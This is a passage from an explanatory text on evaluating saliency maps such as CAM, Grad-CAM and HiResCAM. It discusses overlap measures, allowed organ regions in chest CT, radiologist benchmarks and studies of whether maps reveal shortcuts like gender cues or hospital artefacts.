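|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 80 | 13 |
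| Person | 29.4 | 23.5 | 65 | 22 |
| Airplane | 36.0 | 36.0 | 60 | 14 |
| Bird | 29.4 | 30.9 | 61 | 26 |
| Train | 41.5 | 43.0 | 62 | 16 |
| Bus | 48.3 | 45.6 | 38 | 47 |

The workers' judgements did not always match IoU. They found Grad-CAM more focused on trains and birds, although HiResCAM overlapped those objects slightly better, and the reverse happened for buses. Part of the mismatch may arise because the overlap figures cover the whole validation set, while the workers saw only about a dozen pairs per class. People may also prefer large, round highlights. In either case, the workers' preferences are not evidence of accuracy, because HiResCAM gives the exact map for these networks.

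Draelos and Carin conclude from the low IoU values that their networks partly used backgrounds and related objects. They may be right, but IoU also falls when a network uses only part of an object. If a network recognised dogs only by their heads, and heads made up a fifth of each dog's area, a perfect map would highlight only the heads and have an IoU of 20%. The share of the map's positive values inside the object's outline would distinguish the two cases better, although the coarse grid would still make this measure imprecise.

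### Localisation methods since CAM

Overlap is the right measure for users who only want to find the object. Researchers have tried to make CAM cover more of each object by hiding random parts of the training images, erasing the most distinctive part or mixing patches from different images. Choe and colleagues note that reported top-1 localisation accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on photographs of birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

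Choe and colleagues found that much of this progress was illusory. The newer methods had extra settings, which some researchers had tuned on the test images. Choe and colleagues instead tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the best using a separate set of labelled images.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents their results under a later version of the measure. For ImageNet and the bird photographs, this version averages over three levels of required overlap. For OpenImages, the measure is average precision over pixels. Each figure is a mean over three networks.

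| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| HaS | 62.6 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| SPG | 62.2 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 |

CAM has the highest overall mean, but by only 0.3 points, and the ranking depends on the network. On the bird photographs, ACoL beat CAM by 3.5 points with a ResNet but lost by 6.3 points with VGG. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the study, also reports that classification and localisation performance are not closely correlated.

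Choe and colleagues also trained a model directly on the few labelled images that the other methods had used only for tuning, and it localised objects better than all of those methods. Someone who has ten images per class with boxes, and only wants more boxes, should therefore train on those images.

Choe and colleagues also explain why class labels alone may not be enough to find an object. Suppose a photograph with a patch of water has a 90% chance of being labelled "duck", while one with a patch showing a duck's feet has only a 60% chance, because the feet are usually under water. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, even if the network has learned both probabilities perfectly. They suggest adding photographs of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet, which would change the probabilities.

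Newer methods such as Sabaghi and Oramas's have since moved well past CAM, but with maps that no longer explain the class score.

### Allowed organs in chest CT scans

In medicine, experts often know which organ should contain the evidence, even without an outline of the disease. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* uses this knowledge to evaluate AxialNet, a network trained on a collection of 36,316 scans to detect 80 kinds of abnormality. HiResCAM remains exact for AxialNet because the network scores each slice of a scan with one fully connected layer and then averages the scores, which is a linear operation.

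Outlining every abnormality by hand would have taken decades, so Draelos and Carin built "allowed regions" automatically:

1. A rule-based program reads the radiologist's report and extracts each abnormality and its location. "Nodule in the right upper lobe", for example, gives the right lung.
2. Another program finds the lungs by separating dark, air-filled areas from denser tissue, discarding areas that touch the edge of the slice, and keeping the largest ones. It splits the lungs down the middle and marks the area between them that contains the heart and great vessels.
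3. The allowed region for each abnormality is the organ from the first step, as outlined in the second.

The second program missed at least one lung in 4% of scans, and for those scans Draelos and Carin replaced its outlines with a rough division of the scan into halves. They inspected many of the other outlines but had no hand-drawn ones to compare them with.

Their measure, OrganIoU, is the share of the highlighted values that lies inside the allowed region, which isn't an intersection over union despite the name. A map could score 100% by highlighting only one cell in the correct lung, even one far from the nodule.

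They trained one version of AxialNet on the labels alone and another with an added penalty for HiResCAM values outside the allowed regions. These are the average OrganIoU percentages on the test set:

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Labels and penalty | 21.4 | 27.6 |

HiResCAM's figure rose from 20.7% to 27.6%, a gain of 6.9 percentage points that the paper describes as a 33% improvement. HiResCAM is exact here, so the rise reflects a change in the evidence the network used. Grad-CAM's figure rose by only 1.3 points, so someone relying on it would have missed most of the change. Even after the penalty, more than 70% of the highlighted values were outside the allowed organs on average.

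For some lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Draelos and Carin suggest that these abnormalities activate channels that respond to light grey tissue, and that the heart is a lighter grey than the lung around it. Grad-CAM gives such a channel the same weight everywhere, so it highlights the heart even if the classification head makes little use of the channel there.

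HiResCAM also revealed a likely shortcut: the first network may have used body fat as a cue for atherosclerosis (hardened arteries). When it predicted atherosclerosis in an overweight patient, the map highlighted fat in the body wall instead of the vessel. The predicted probability was 170% above the network's average for this patient, but only 108% above it for a thinner patient with clearly visible calcifications. After training with the penalty, the thinner patient's probability was 157% above average. This comparison involves only two patients.

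The allowed regions also rest on a medical judgement that the right evidence lies in the same organ as the abnormality. Draelos and Carin acknowledge that when a patient's cancer has spread, nodules in the liver are a real clue to nodules in the lung, but the penalty trains the network to ignore the liver nodules.

### Radiologists' outlines and breast ultrasound

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared maps from seven methods with a stricter reference, radiologists' outlines of the abnormalities themselves. They also measured how well other radiologists matched those outlines. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. Its maps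 tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident.

Enlarging a small grid would be expected to produce a gap for small and complex shapes, regardless of what the network used. The study is a good reason not to treat a heatmap as an outline of the disease, but it can't show whether the maps misrepresented the networks.

More recently, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained networks to produce maps that match the outlines, rewarding a network when its Grad-CAM map was brighter inside the object's outline than outside it. They tested six architectures on breast ultrasound images, pets and flowers. For comparison, they also trained networks to match approximate regions derived from CLIP.

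On the ultrasound images, the average IoU was between 33.8 and 42.8% for networks trained on outlines and between 1.8 and 2.8% for those trained on the CLIP regions. A large difference was likely, because the test used the same kind of outlines that the first group had trained on. More surprisingly, the networks with higher IoU were not consistently more accurate at classification. MaxViT had an IoU of 38.7% and an accuracy of 89.9% with the outlines, compared with 2.6% and 90.3% with the CLIP regions. Across all 18 combinations of network and dataset, each kind of training had the higher accuracy in about half. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its map will overlap the object.

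Training with the outlines gave higher average accuracy than ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations, although not all the gains were statistically significant. Outlines can therefore help in training even if overlap with them is a poor test of an explanation.

Hundal and colleagues also tested faithfulness separately, by removing and restoring pixels. The area under the removal curve was 39% lower with their method than with the CLIP regions, and the area under the insertion curve was about 35% higher. This makes it less likely that training changed only the maps. But the two sets of curves come from different networks, which may differ in their sensitivity to missing pixels. The test also replaced pixels only with black, which failed to separate the methods in the breast MRI study.

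### Finding bias in a doctor and nurse classifier

Maps can also help people discover that a network uses the wrong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on validation images from the same source, but its accuracy was only 82% on a test set with men and women balanced in each class.

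Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hair. The network had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the size of each class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

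The maps gave a useful lead, but the balanced test set had already exposed a problem, and sorting the errors by gender would have pointed to the same cause. Selvaraju and colleagues did not test whether someone without the maps would have taken longer to find the cause, or missed it.

The chest CT paper describes how Zech and colleagues used CAM to study a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. The network picked up on metal tokens and on artefacts of processing and compression that revealed which hospital an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

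### Whether users notice an unexpected cue

In both cases, the people reading the maps were researchers looking for a problem. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether other users would find one. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw images, predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The table shows the median ratings for three of the networks.

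| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the network that relied on the background, most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But their ratings of the network varied widely, and some still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the normal network's. Participants rejected the network trained with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because of its predictions. This is worrying because a network that relies on the background can still give the right answers when the usual background is present.

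The study used noisy pixel maps, so it doesn't show how people would respond to Grad-CAM or HiResCAM. A smooth patch over the bamboo might be easier to notice. But the study does show that users can see that a map highlights the wrong area and still not draw the right conclusion about the network.

In a later paper, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation methods reveal spurious cues that the user doesn't know about in advance. The methods did not do so reliably, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a spurious cue when it did not, so a user looking for a particular shortcut may wrongly conclude that the network uses it.

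### Where the evidence was, but not what it was

A map shows which places in an image mattered, but not which property of those places the network used. If it highlights a blurred background, the network might have responded to the background's colour, texture or blur. Similarly, if it highlights a nurse's face, the map alone can't show whether the network used hair length, make-up or a surgical cap. Selvaraju and colleagues also needed the network's errors and the counts of men and women to identify gender as the likely cue.

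Even an exact map has this limit, because it adds up the channels. In the two-channel example, the top-left cell's value of 6 came from the first channel, but the map would show the same value if it had come from the second, even though the two channels might detect very different things, such as a stethoscope and long hair.

Draelos and Carin describe a worse case, in which a network detects pneumonia from compression artefacts inside the lungs. The map would highlight the correct organ and have a high OrganIoU, and a radiologist would have no reason to object to it.

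To find out which property mattered, a user has to change one property of the highlighted region at a time and run the network again. For the nurse, the user could edit the hair and leave the face alone. For the X-ray, the user could recompress the image so that the artefacts change but the lungs look the same. If the score then changes, the network was using the artefacts, even if the heatmap looked sensible.
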